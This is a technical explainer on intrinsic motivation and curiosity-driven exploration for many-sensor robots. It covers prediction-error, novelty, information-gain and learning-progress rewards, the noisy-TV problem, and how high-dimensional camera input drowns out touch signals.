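# Intrinsic motivation and curiosity in robots with many sensors and actuators

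## How a robot can be rewarded for exploring

In robotics and machine learning, intrinsic motivation is a family of methods for making a robot explore when nobody has set it a task, or when the task is too hard to succeed at by luck. The term comes from psychology, where it covers what people and animals do for its own sake, such as play. In a robot, a program computes a numerical reward from the robot's own experience, for instance from how badly the robot predicted its sensor readings, and a learning algorithm changes the robot's behaviour to collect more of that reward. The methods matter most for robots with many joints and sensors, which almost never discover a useful skill by accident.

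### Learning from reward

Rewarding a robot for exploring builds on reinforcement learning, which means improving by trial and error under a numerical score. For example, a robot arm might sit on a table with a camera above it, touch sensors in its fingertips and a few blocks within reach. Many times a second, the arm's computer receives an observation, which consists of the camera image, the touch readings and the arm's own joint angles and speeds (proprioception). It sends back an action, a set of commands to the actuators, which here are the motors that turn the joints. The rule that turns observations into actions is called the policy. It is now usually a neural network, and learning means changing it. After each action, the learning program, called the agent, also receives a reward, which is a single number, such as 1 if a block has just landed in a box and 0 otherwise. One attempt,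 from a starting position to a stopping point perhaps five seconds later, is called an episode or trial.

The agent tries to maximise more than the next reward. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, describes its objective as the expected return, the total reward it expects over the future, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

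Here $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1. At 0.99, a reward that comes 100 steps later counts about 37% as much. Many agents learn to predict this return and treat a rise in the prediction as a reward, so a firm grasp is rewarded before the block gets near the box.

An episode is still useful after it ends. Many algorithms store old episodes and keep training the current policy on them. This is called off-policy learning because the data came from earlier or different policies. Old data can also help with goals the robot wasn't pursuing at the time. If a robot tries to push a block to the right but sends it left, it can use the record of that failure to learn how to send a block left. Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer (2017), in *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning*, built a robot that stored every trial for this reason.

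### Why a rare reward teaches nothing at first

A standard example of how an extrinsic reward can go wrong is the small humanoid robot described in *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Oudeyer, 2018). The robot sits in front of two joysticks, one of which steers a toy crane that can push a ball the robot can't reach. Suppose an engineer wants the ball to roll forward fast. An extrinsic reward is a number given to the agent for success at a task its designers set, and here it is proportional to the ball's forward speed and zero whenever the ball stays still. The program starts with no concept of a tool and no information that the objects affect one another.

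Standard algorithms improve a policy by hill-climbing. They vary the commands a little, compare the rewards, and shift the policy towards whatever scored higher. If every variation scores zero, the algorithm cannot tell which way to shift the policy. Learning to predict the return doesn't help either, because the correct prediction is zero everywhere the robot has been. Until the ball first moves, the robot moves at random, and most random movements of this arm do not even touch a joystick.

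If a robot relies on luck and each trial succeeds independently with probability $p$, the expected number of trials up to the first success is $1/p$, and the chance of no success after $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Forestier and colleagues needed about ten hours for 5,000 trials on the physical robot, or 7.2 seconds per trial. At that rate, if $p$ is 1 in 10,000, the average wait is 10,000 trials, or 20 hours. However, 37% of robots would still have had no success after 20 hours, and a 95% chance of at least one success takes about 30,000 trials, or 60 hours. If $p$ is one in a million, the average wait is 83 days of continuous trials.

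Odds like these occurred in an enlarged version of the study, where Forestier, Portelas and colleagues (2017) added a task in the video game Minecraft. The agent has to find a pickaxe, break blocks with it and then push a cart that stands behind them. Random policies found the pickaxe in 0.04% of episodes and broke a block in 0.00025%. They never moved the cart in 800,000 episodes, so the chance per episode is below about 1 in 270,000, with 95% confidence.

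The same study measured how often one discovery led to another on the joystick robot. Random arm movements shifted the left joystick in 2.9% of trials. While the robot practised with the left joystick, it hit the right one in 3.3% of trials, and while it practised with the right one, it moved the toy in 23%. If the robot makes these discoveries one at a time, the expected waits of roughly 34, 30 and 4 trials add up to about 70. If a single movement had to achieve all three by luck, the probabilities would multiply and the expected wait would be about 4,500 trials. The figure of 70 is a rough guide at best, because the percentages are averages over long runs and the robot needs practice at each stage before they hold.

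A reward for moving the ball cannot produce that sequence. The left joystick controls nothing, so an engineer would have no reason to reward the robot for touching it, but the robot discovers the right joystick by playing with the left one. Forestier and colleagues also tested robots that practised only with the ball from the start. These robots explored no more of any object's possible movements than robots moving at random, and in some cases less.

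An engineer could instead reward partial progress, but the robot can then get stuck. Oudeyer imagines a baby who wants a box of sweets on top of a kitchen cupboard and is guided by its distance from the box. The baby crawls to the foot of the cupboard, stretches out an arm, and stays there. To reach the sweets, it would have to learn to walk and then push a chair across the room, which would bring it no closer for months. Researchers call such rewards deceptive.

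### Paying the robot for its own experience

An intrinsic reward is a number that the agent computes from its own experience. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 research agenda, requires that the computation use only what the agent observes during its lifetime, and no hidden properties of the environment. A reward tied to a particular object, such as a ball, needs someone to decide that the object matters and build a signal for it, but a program can detect that its last prediction was wrong without any such decision.

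Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, call a robot's reward intrinsic if the measure behind it ignores what the sensor channels mean. A reward for surprise qualifies, since a surprising value is surprising in any channel. A reward for a full battery does not, even though the robot computes it on board, because it depends on one channel being the battery gauge. They warn against equating "intrinsic" with "internal", since a child who does homework to get a good job later has an internal motive, but the homework is still a means to something else. Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, doubt that there is a sharp line between intrinsic and extrinsic rewards and argue from evolution for a continuum. The dispute makes little difference to the engineering because, as Barto points out, the same learning process works on either kind of reward signal,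 and only the mechanism that generates the signal is new.

Where a task exists as well, designers usually add the two. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the common form,

$$r = r^{e} + \eta_t\, r^{i},$$

with $r^{e}$ the extrinsic reward, $r^{i}$ the intrinsic one and $\eta_t$ a scale that can shrink over time. Shrinking it has a purpose: a bonus that never fades can leave the robot with a policy that is good at earning the bonus and second-rate at the task. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a weighted average instead, with weights $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, so that more curiosity always means less attention to the task. At $\lambda = 1$ the robot ignores the task altogether.

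Here is the whole loop once round for the arm on the table, with prediction error as the intrinsic reward and made-up numbers.

1. The arm acts. Its policy, with some randomness added, pushes the fingers against a block.
2. The arm senses the result. A touch reading jumps to 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. The program scores the experience. It contains a world model, a learned predictor of what the robot will sense next, given what it senses now and what it does. The model had forecast 0.1, and the gap of 0.7 becomes the reward.
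4. The learning algorithm updates the policy, so that pushes of this sort become more likely.
5. The same experience trains the world model, so that its next forecast for such a push is closer to the truth.

Ordinary reinforcement learning lacks the last step, which makes the reward for an action shrink as the model improves. After twenty pushes the model might forecast 0.75, and the push that once earned 0.7 then earns 0.05, even though the action and its result are the same. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) described how the controller gets "bored" as its predictions improve and turns to parts of the environment that it cannot yet predict. *Curiosity and Metacognition* (Desvaux, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) presents the arrangement as two loops. The lower loop interacts with the world and updates the model, while the higher loop tracks how the learning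 is going, computes the reward and selects what to try next.

The policy's reward keeps changing as it succeeds, because the model learns to predict the results of the actions being rewarded. An arm that has become good at pushing blocks may stop pushing them, and further training can overwrite the skill unless something preserves it. Stored rewards also become outdated. A reward of 0.7 in memory records how wrong the model was at the time, so a policy that trains on it later will seek out events the model can now predict. The program can at least recompute the reward from the stored observations with the current model, since this requires no outside evaluation.

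### Where the idea came from

Psychologists studied the motivation to explore before roboticists did. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* traces this work to Harlow's 1950 observation that monkeys would work at complex puzzles without a reward. According to Oudeyer and Kaplan, the first explanations added a drive to manipulate or explore to existing drives such as hunger and pain. White objected in 1959 that exploration differs from hunger because it does not correct a deficit in the body. He proposed that people are motivated by having an effect on their surroundings. Berlyne focused on situations instead and found that those of intermediate novelty were the most rewarding. Csikszentmihalyi later made a similar claim about challenge.

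Computer scientists had experimented with "interestingness" since Lenat's AM program of 1976, but Schmidhuber put curiosity into the form that the field still uses. He defined it as the desire to improve a world model and used an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm to satisfy it. He had noticed that rewarding raw error draws the controller towards things that are inherently unpredictable, so he rewarded improvement in the model's reliability instead. In a small simulated world of 100 states with partly random reactions, the model's error fell up to ten times faster than under random exploration.

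Intrinsic motivation came to robots through developmental robotics, which borrows from the way infants learn. In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) argued that engineers who want a robot to learn something hard tend to design a series of easier versions by hand, which is unworkable for thousands of tasks, and that they often misjudge what is easy for a robot. Their system paired a predictor with a second module that learned how large the predictor's errors would be, and rewarded the robot in situations where those errors were falling. On a baby's play mat, a four-legged robot first spent its time on what was easy to learn and then moved on to harder things, without anyone setting the order.

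Singh and Barto came from reinforcement learning and cared most about the skills an agent keeps after exploring. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Chentanez, Barto and Singh (2004) wanted agents to use idle exploration to build a hierarchy of reusable skills for later problems. They demonstrated this in simulation, and Soni and Singh applied it to Sony's robot dog in *Reinforcement Learning of Hierarchical Skills on the Sony Aibo robot*.

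### Knowledge, competence and scale

Two kinds of reward reflect Schmidhuber's interest in prediction and White's interest in having an effect. Oudeyer and Kaplan call a reward knowledge-based if it compares what the robot predicted with what it then sensed, and competence-based if it compares a goal the robot set itself with what it achieved. Desvaux and colleagues still divide the field this way in 2026.

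A robot can have knowledge without competence, or the reverse. The joystick robot had a lamp near it that it could not reach. A world model soon predicts perfectly that the lamp will stay where it is, but the robot still has no control over it. An arm might also learn to sweep any block off the table on request without being able to predict where the block will land. A knowledge reward therefore disappears once the robot can predict what happens, whether or not it can do anything useful about it. A competence reward keeps the robot practising, but it requires goals, which have to come from some description of what could happen.

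Either kind of reward is easy to compute for one arm and one touch sensor. It was already much harder for the joystick robot. Forestier and colleagues described the outcome of each five-second movement with 310 numbers, which traced the paths of 15 objects. Of those numbers, 180 belonged to objects that the robot could not move, two of which moved at random. A robot with cameras and touch-sensitive skin takes in far more data, and almost every observation differs from all earlier ones in some detail, so it is hard to decide what should count as new.

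Problems on the motor side start just as early. The arm had only four joints, but each movement took 32 numbers to specify. Even if each number had just two settings, there would be 4.3 billion possible movements, and trying them all at 7.2 seconds each would take nearly a thousand years. Most of those trials would be wasted, because large regions of such a space produce either nothing notable or the same result repeatedly. An intrinsic reward can be used to judge a movement only after the robot has made it, so a robot with dozens of motors or muscles also needs a way to produce movements worth scoring.

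## Rewards for surprise, novelty and learning progress

When the arm in the earlier example pushed a block, its reward was the difference between the touch reading its world model predicted and the actual reading. This is the oldest knowledge-based reward, and its serious fault is that a truly random event keeps producing reward forever. Most later knowledge-based rewards try to fix this, each with a different assumption about which errors to reward.

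### Raw prediction error

With many sensor channels, the program combines the gaps in all of them:

$$r_t = \lVert f(o_t, a_t) - o_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

Here $o_t$ is what the robot senses at step $t$, $a_t$ is its action, and $f$ is the world model. The bars and the square mean that the program squares the gap in each channel and adds up the results. Squaring makes the reward fade faster. When the gap for a block push shrinks from 0.7 to 0.05, the reward falls from 0.49 to 0.0025.

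*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) treats squared error as one case of surprisal, $-\log p(o_{t+1} \mid o_t, a_t)$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave the actual outcome. An outcome with a forecast probability of 0.5 gives a reward of about 0.7, and one with a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. If the forecast is a bell curve of fixed width around the predicted value, surprisal equals squared error, apart from constants.

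Now suppose a robot can spend its time on any of three sensor channels. It has mastered the first, the angle of its own elbow, and the average error there stays at 0.02. The second is the touch reading when it pushes a block, where practice brings the error down from 0.80 to 0.50. The third is the hiss of a broken microphone, with an average error of 1.0 however long the robot listens. Learning progress, the rate at which error falls, gives a very different ranking from the error itself:

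| Channel | Error before practice | Error after practice | Reward for error | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elbow angle (mastered) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Block touch (learnable) | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80, falling to 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Microphone (noise) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

A policy that maximises prediction error listens to the noise from the microphone, while a policy that maximises learning progress pushes blocks. Practice with the blocks strengthens the first policy's preference for the noise, because it widens the gap in prediction error between the noise and the blocks from 0.20 to 0.50.

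### The noisy-TV problem

Researchers call this attraction to randomness the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment about a curious agent in front of a television showing static. In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues explain that better learning does not solve the problem, because even with a perfect world model, the average surprisal of a random event equals its entropy, a measure of how unpredictable it is. The agent therefore seeks out whatever has the most entropy.

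A lawful event can also look random to a robot with a small model, a poor learning algorithm or a missing sensor. Oudeyer and colleagues imagined a robot that keeps running into a wall at speed because it can't predict the bounce, which depends on details of its body and the wall that it cannot know.

Burda and colleagues had not met the problem in their experiments on games, so they built a test for it. Their agent started in the room furthest from the goal in a simulated nine-room maze and received an extrinsic reward of 1 only when it reached the goal. It never found the goal in any trial without an intrinsic reward, but typically learned to reach it every time once prediction error was added as a reward. The team then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach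 the goal consistently after a long enough run, perhaps because reaching the goal was also rewarded.

### Predicting only what the robot can affect

One remedy is to predict less. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of leaves moving in a breeze. A model that forecasts every pixel will always get the leaves wrong, even though they make no difference to the agent. The team wanted features, a compressed description of the image, that would keep what the agent controls and what can affect it, and drop everything else. Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) learns such features as follows:

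1. An encoder network $\phi$ compresses the images before and after an action into two lists of numbers.
2. An inverse model guesses from the two lists which action the agent took. Its mistakes train the encoder as well, so the encoder keeps details that help to identify the action.
3. A forward model $f$ predicts the second list from the first list and the action.
4. The forward model's error becomes the reward, with $\eta$ setting its size:

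$$r_t = \frac{\eta}{2} \lVert f(\phi(o_t), a_t) - \phi(o_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

Leaves don't help predict the agent's last action, so training does not push the encoder to keep information about them. In the experiments, the encoder reduced four small greyscale frames (7,056 pixel values in total) to 288 numbers.

Pathak and colleagues tested agents in a maze from the video game Doom, where the best route to the goal took 270 steps. They replaced 40% of the image with white noise. The agent with inverse-model features achieved a perfect score, while an agent rewarded for errors in predicting pixels struggled, although it had managed the same maze without noise.

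That noise appeared whatever the agent did, and the method handles such noise best. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) points out that the method fails when the agent has a remote control, as in the maze with the television, and calls this an action-dependent noisy TV. If one action changes the channel, a changed picture is good evidence that the agent took that action, so the encoder retains the picture and the forward model keeps failing to predict it. A robot that shakes a box of loose screws has the same problem.

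Burda and colleagues note that the features may also miss important things that the agent cannot immediately affect. For example, Pathak and colleagues wanted the features to represent an approaching vehicle, but the training guarantees this only if the vehicle helps to identify the agent's actions.

The large-scale study also casts doubt on how much the inverse model contributes. Burda and colleagues trained agents on 48 Atari games without access to the score, then used the score to evaluate them. Rewarding prediction errors in raw pixels worked badly in every game where they compared feature types. Agents with inverse-model features outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the games, and agents whose encoder was an untrained network with fixed random weights did so in 70%. Much of the benefit in these games therefore seems to come from compressing the image. Random features also never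 change during training, so the forward model doesn't have to keep adjusting to new ones.

### Counting visits

A novelty reward depends on how often the robot has been in a situation, whether or not it can predict what follows. If the program can list all situations, it keeps a table of visits $n(s)$ to each situation $s$ and pays

$$r_t = \frac{1}{n(s)} \quad \text{or} \quad r_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n(s)}}.$$

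On the hundredth visit the first version pays 0.01 and the second 0.1, so the second keeps the robot returning for longer.

The table soon becomes too large to fill. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes a simulated two-legged walker whose sensor readings and motor commands comprise 26 numbers. With only ten possible values per number, the table would need $10^{26}$ entries, and filling it once at a million visits a second would take about three trillion years. With finer divisions, nearly every situation has a count of one or zero, and the reward is the same everywhere.

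Density models offer a substitute called a pseudo-count. A density model estimates how probable each observation is, given everything seen so far, and it generalises between similar observations. Suppose it gives an observation the probability $\rho$, and then gives it the higher probability $\rho'$ after training on it once. If these were proportions in an ordinary table with $N$ entries in total, they would be $n/N$ and $(n+1)/(N+1)$. Solving the two equations for $n$ gives

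$$n = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}.$$

If the probability rises from 0.010 to 0.012, $n$ is about 4.9, and the square-root bonus is 0.45. Even if the robot has never made exactly this observation, the similar ones it has made count as about five visits.

Whether rewards based on counts keep a program away from a noisy television depends on what it counts. The 2021 paper reports that programs with such rewards reliably avoided the television in small grid worlds, where the number of cells is limited and each cell's bonus runs out. If the program counts camera images instead, each new frame of static earns a bonus as a new situation. Pathak and colleagues raise the same objection to methods that extend counting to continuous observations.

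### Random network distillation

Another way to measure novelty is to give a network an arbitrary problem and see which inputs it has been trained on. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) does this with two networks, training one to copy the other, which is called distillation.

1. The program creates a target network $g$ with random weights and never changes it.
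2. A second network, the predictor $\hat g$, trains to reproduce the target's output for each observation the agent makes.
3. The remaining difference is the reward:

$$r_t = \lVert \hat g(o_{t+1}) - g(o_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

The predictor matches the target's meaningless outputs well only for observations that resemble its training data, so a large error indicates something unfamiliar. Burda and colleagues tested this by training a predictor on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros, with varying numbers of another digit added. Its error on new images of that digit was lower when the training set contained more examples of it. The reward would disappear if the predictor learned to copy the target perfectly on every input, but ordinary training did not produce such a predictor.

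A world model can make errors because it has seen too little data, because the outcome is random, because it lacks information or capacity, or because training failed to find the best model. Only the first is a reason to explore. Random network distillation (RND) avoids errors from random outcomes and lack of capacity, because its predictor learns a fixed function of the observation and can have the same structure as that function.

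The method became known for its results on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. Without access to the score, agents consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level. When they also received the score, the best agent often found 22. Most of these experiments used 1.97 billion frames of play, far more experience than a physical robot could collect.

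If the intrinsic return stops at "game over", an agent that dies on a risky jump towards an unexplored room loses everything it might have discovered later. Burda and colleagues let the return continue into the next game, so dying only meant replaying familiar rooms. Agents trained without the game's score found more rooms this way, and one found 21.

RND is still vulnerable to static. The target's output is fixed for any given frame, but the predictor has never trained on each new frame of noise, so static can keep producing a bonus indefinitely. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) addresses a different weakness, the inconsistency of the bonus between situations. Its method draws the target's output from a normal distribution, so one can calculate how the bonus shrinks with experience.

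### Information gain

Instead of rewarding an outcome for being improbable, a program can reward it for changing the world model. The model then needs to include its own uncertainty, which takes the form of a probability distribution over its parameters $\theta$. Houthooft and colleagues reward the distance between this belief before and after an observation:

$$r_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(\theta \mid \xi_t, a_t, o_{t+1}) \,\big\Vert\, p(\theta \mid \xi_t)\,\big]$$

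The history $\xi_t$ is everything the robot has done and sensed so far. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two beliefs are identical and grows as they become more different.

Tossing a coin shows why this reward can resist noise. After five heads in ten tosses, another head moves the estimated chance of heads from 0.5 to 0.545. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, another head moves it only from 0.5 to 0.5005. The toss is still as hard to predict, but a robot would learn almost nothing from it.

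An exact belief over the weights of a neural network takes too much computation, so VIME, the method of Houthooft and colleagues, approximates it with a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each weight, treating the weights as independent. After each step, it calculates how far that experience would shift the means and spreads. If only the mean of one weight shifts, that weight contributes $(\Delta\mu)^2 / 2\sigma^2$ to the reward. A shift of 0.1 adds 0.005 to the reward when the spread is 1 and 0.5 when the spread is 0.1, so the same shift gives a larger reward when the belief is more confident.

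In 2016 the team tested VIME on tasks such as making a simulated two-legged "cheetah" run, with a reward only after it had moved forward more than five units. Adding random noise to the motor commands almost never led to the goal on such tasks, and VIME did much better. Pathak and colleagues later reported mean scores of 46% for VIME and 100% for ICM in the Doom maze, but the two methods used different learning algorithms, and the VIME figures came from another paper.

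The protection against noise depends on the accuracy of the approximate belief. A random channel keeps producing reward until the belief represents it as random, with little uncertainty left. When *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (2017) replaced VIME's belief with a better approximation and kept the rest of the learning algorithm the same, exploration improved considerably on all three tasks tested.

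### Learning progress and the trouble with measuring it

Learning progress needs no probabilities. In its simplest form, the program measures the world model's error on an experience, trains the model on that experience and measures the error again:

$$r_t = e_t(\theta_t) - e_t(\theta_{t+1})$$

Here $e_t(\theta)$ is the error on the experience of step $t$ with model parameters $\theta$. The assumption is that training does not reduce error on pure noise. This is true of future noise but not of the sample the model has just trained on. If the microphone reads 0.9, a training step moves the forecast towards 0.9, which reduces the error on that reading but doesn't help predict the next one. The robot is therefore rewarded for some progress on noise that isn't real.

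Fresh readings avoid this bias but vary too much to show progress from one push to the next. Suppose the error on the block channel falls from 0.80 to 0.50 over 100 pushes, or 0.003 per push, and single readings on both the block and microphone channels have a standard deviation of 0.2 around their averages. The difference between two successive readings then has a standard deviation of 0.28, which is 94 times the progress in one push. If the program compares the two channels using these differences, the microphone appears to be improving faster 49.7% of the time, so the comparison is barely better than chance.

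Averaging over more readings makes estimates of progress more reliable but delays them. Oudeyer and colleagues typically averaged over 25 readings and compared the result with its value 15 readings earlier. With this method, the block channel's expected progress is 0.045, with a standard deviation of about 0.044, and the microphone shows more progress than the block only 23% of the time. Comparing the average of the first 50 pushes with that of the last 50 cuts this to 0.4%, but the robot must first make all 100 pushes, and by then much of the progress is over.

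A robot that switches between activities creates another false signal. When it leaves the microphone for its elbow, its latest error drops from 1.0 to 0.02. A program that looked only at the order of events would record progress of 0.98, over three times the real progress on the blocks, and would reward the robot for switching. Oudeyer and colleagues therefore compared errors only within the same kind of situation, and had the program work out the kinds itself:

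1. It stores each experience as a list of numbers covering the sensor readings, the motor commands and the result. At first all experiences belong to one region.
2. When a region is full, at 250 experiences in their simulation, the program splits it in two at a threshold on one of the numbers. It chooses the number and the threshold that make the results within each half as similar as possible.
3. Each region has its own predictor and its own list of past errors. New regions inherit the list of the region they came from.
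4. The fall in a region's smoothed error is its learning progress.
5. To choose an action, the program draws a sample of possible actions, looks up the region of each, and usually takes the one whose region has the highest recent progress. Sometimes it acts at random, which also provides new measurements from neglected regions.

They tested the algorithm on a simulated two-wheeled robot that could set its wheel speeds and emit a sound. Its only sensor measured the distance to a toy. Sounds in one band of pitches made the toy move at random, so the distance was unpredictable. Sounds in a second band made it jump to the robot, so the distance was easy to predict. Sounds in the third band made it stand still, and the distance then depended on the wheel speeds in a way that took practice to predict.

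The first split, after 250 actions, separated the easy band from the other two almost exactly. The robot concentrated on the easy band, then moved to the difficult one, and made little use of the random band. At first a robot acting at random learned the difficult band faster, because a third of its actions fell there. The curious robot overtook it after about 3,000 actions. Over 100 repetitions, the curious robot reached its final accuracy about 2.6 times sooner than the random robot. In the typical run that the team plotted, a robot that sought the largest errors started more slowly than the random robot, because it spent its time on situations where it could learn nothing.

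Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, replace the regions with a neural network. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), updates the world model at intervals and trains a second network, $h$, to estimate how large the error was before the latest update:

$$r_t = h(o_t, a_t) - \log e_t$$

Here $e_t$ is the mean squared error of the current world model, and $h$ estimates the logarithm of the earlier error. Because $h$ learns from many experiences, it gives an average, whereas the one-step formula uses a single reading. Hou and colleagues proved, for a simplified model of the noise, that the average is needed because a reward based on a single reading can be negative even when the model has gained information. With the average, the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero.

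The logarithm makes the reward depend on proportional improvement. Reducing squared error from 0.80 to 0.50 gives a reward of 0.47, and so does reducing it from 0.008 to 0.005. A robot could therefore keep receiving substantial rewards for tiny refinements of something it has almost mastered.

### Subtracting the error that will never go away

A more direct approach is to estimate how much of the error is noise and subtract it. The 2021 paper on noisy televisions has the world model forecast the variance of each outcome, $\Sigma$, along with the outcome itself, and pays

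$$r_t = \lVert f(o_t, a_t) - o_{t+1} \rVert^2 - \lambda\, \Sigma(o_t, a_t),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the correction. The reward for noise disappears only after the variance forecast has caught up. When Hou and colleagues tried this on pairs of digit images, some predictable and some random, the rewards took about 400 training steps to approach zero, against 150 for LPM. In the meantime the two kinds of pair earned different amounts, so an agent would temporarily have favoured the random ones.

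Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, derive a similar subtraction from a different starting point. They ask how much each training step improves the world model's predictions of everything the agent has experienced so far. Recalculating all those errors at every step would be far too slow. But if the program adds up the improvements over a whole run, with no discounting, the error after one step cancels against the error before the next. All that remains for each experience is the error when it happened minus the error of the finished model. This gives the reward

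$$r_t = e_t - c(o_t, a_t),$$

where $c$ estimates the error that will be left when learning is over. If $c$ is zero, the formula is raw prediction error. If $c$ is the error after one more training step, it is one-step learning progress.

In the three-channel example, a perfect $c$ would be 0.02 for the elbow and 1.0 for the microphone, so the reward for both would be zero. If the block channel can eventually be predicted perfectly, its reward is 0.80 at first and 0.50 after practice. Unlike learning progress, this reward reflects how much the robot still has to learn, so it doesn't disappear when learning temporarily slows.

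The finished model does not exist during training, so a second network, the critic, instead learns to predict the error left after each update. The critic can average over similar situations, and predicting the size of an error is easier than predicting the observation itself. But if a skill takes thousands of updates to learn, one update barely reduces the error, so the critic may at first treat learnable error as noise.

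Bhaskara and Wang tested the method on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. In the learnable half, each cell always showed the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while cells in the other half showed a random pattern on every visit. The agent started on the border and took 35,000 steps. The table gives the world model's final error on the learnable half, averaged over five runs, and the share of the last 5,000 steps that the agent spent there.

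| Reward | Final error on learnable half | Late steps in learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |
| RND on the pixel pattern | 6.84 | 1.3% |
| Visit count | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| One-step progress | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| RND on the agent's position | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 | 70.9% |
| Curiosity-Critic given the true noise level | 1.74 | 95.3% |

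The two RND results confirm that its protection against noise depends on the input. The bonus faded as each cell became familiar when RND received the agent's position, but RND failed almost as badly as prediction error when it received pixels. One-step progress did worse than no reward, which Bhaskara and Wang attribute to false progress on noisy cells.

The counting agent ended with more than twice the random agent's error, even though it spent more of its late steps in the learnable half. That makes the result hard to attribute to time wasted on noise, as Bhaskara and Wang do. The order in which the counting agent visited the cells may have mattered, since the world model trained on one observation at a time.

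Random movement also had an unusual advantage, because the learnable half was next to the starting point with no walls in the way. The agent had only four possible moves, so the test isolates the effect of noise on the reward but provides no evidence about bodies with many joints.

### How the rewards compare when noise comes and goes

Rewards that resist noise can work less well when there is no noise. Hou and colleagues compared seven rewards on a simulated car in a valley. The car's state was its position and speed, and the agent controlled its engine with a continuous command. They divided the possible states into 100 cells and counted how many the agent visited. In a second version, the agent had an extra command that replaced its observation with random numbers, like a remote control for a noisy television.

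Without noise, the inverse-model reward and a reward for disagreement among several world models each covered 91% of the cells, while LPM covered 77% and RND 46%. With noise, the inverse-model reward fell to 13%, as one would expect when the agent's own action causes the randomness. RND fell to 28%, disagreement to 61% and LPM to 67%. LPM lost the least coverage, but its 6-point lead over disagreement is small compared with the standard deviation of nearly 15 points across its five runs.

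Other comparisons rank these methods differently. In *ARM-FM* (2025), ICM consistently beat RND and disagreement on DoorKey, a set of small grid puzzles. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites an earlier evaluation on Atari games in which none of pseudo-counts, RND and ICM beat an agent that took occasional random actions. A good result in one environment is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a robot, unless the robot's sensors have similar noise and its actions affect that noise in a similar way.

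## Measuring novelty across many sensors

A program can measure surprise from one touch reading with a single subtraction, but when a robot has a camera, touch-sensitive skin and joint sensors, the program has to combine hundreds or thousands of numbers into one reward. How it combines them largely determines what the robot will be curious about.

### Why almost every camera image is new

A camera with only 16 by 16 pixels that records red, green, blue and distance at each pixel produces images of 1,024 numbers each. That is far too many numbers for a table of visit counts, and a little sensor noise is enough to make every image new.

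A program can instead measure how far a new observation is from the closest one in memory. The usual distance is the square root of the summed squared differences, which works well when each observation contains only a few numbers. Suppose an arm reports two joint angles and two joint speeds, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and all values are independent and equally likely. Two random observations are 0.78 apart on average, while the closest of 1,000 stored observations is about 0.12 away. If the closest stored observation is 0.4 away, the arm is clearly doing something unusual.

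With 1,024 such numbers, the average distance is 13.1, and the closest of 1,000 stored observations is still about 12.3 away. The distance combines so many independent differences that large and small ones average out. The average distance is 17 times as long as with four numbers, but the standard deviation is still about 0.25. The nearest stored observation is hardly nearer than the others, so every observation looks about equally new.

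Real images are less extreme, because neighbouring pixels change together. An arm with two joints in front of a fixed background can produce only a two-dimensional family of images, however many pixels the camera has. But noise can change each pixel independently. If each of the image's 1,024 numbers has noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, two images of an unchanged scene are about 0.9 apart, which is more than the average distance between two random readings from the arm's joints.

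Compressing the image before measuring novelty helps, and Pathak and colleagues' encoder did this by keeping the information that identifies the robot's actions. But compression alone does not determine how much weight to give a change in the image relative to a change in touch.

### How a camera drowns out touch

Prediction error has the same weakness. Suppose a robot has this small camera, 16 touch sensors and the four joint readings, all scaled from 0 to 1. Its world model is off by 0.05, an ordinary error, on every camera and joint reading. At the same moment, a finger touches a block, and one touch reading jumps to 0.8 when the model had predicted 0.1. The model predicts the other 15 touch readings perfectly.

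| Sense | Numbers | Summed squared error | Share of total | Mean squared error | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 1,024 | 2.56 | 84% | 0.0025 | 7% |
| Touch | 16 | 0.49 | 16% | 0.0306 | 86% |
| Arm joints | 4 | 0.01 | 0.3% | 0.0025 | 7% |

The contact is the only interesting event, yet it supplies only 16% of the summed squared error. If the light flickers and the camera's error rises from 0.050 to 0.055 per number, the sum grows by 0.54, which is more than the contact adds. For a colour camera with 320 by 320 pixels and an error of 0.05 per number, the sum would be 768, and the contact would add less than 0.1% to that.

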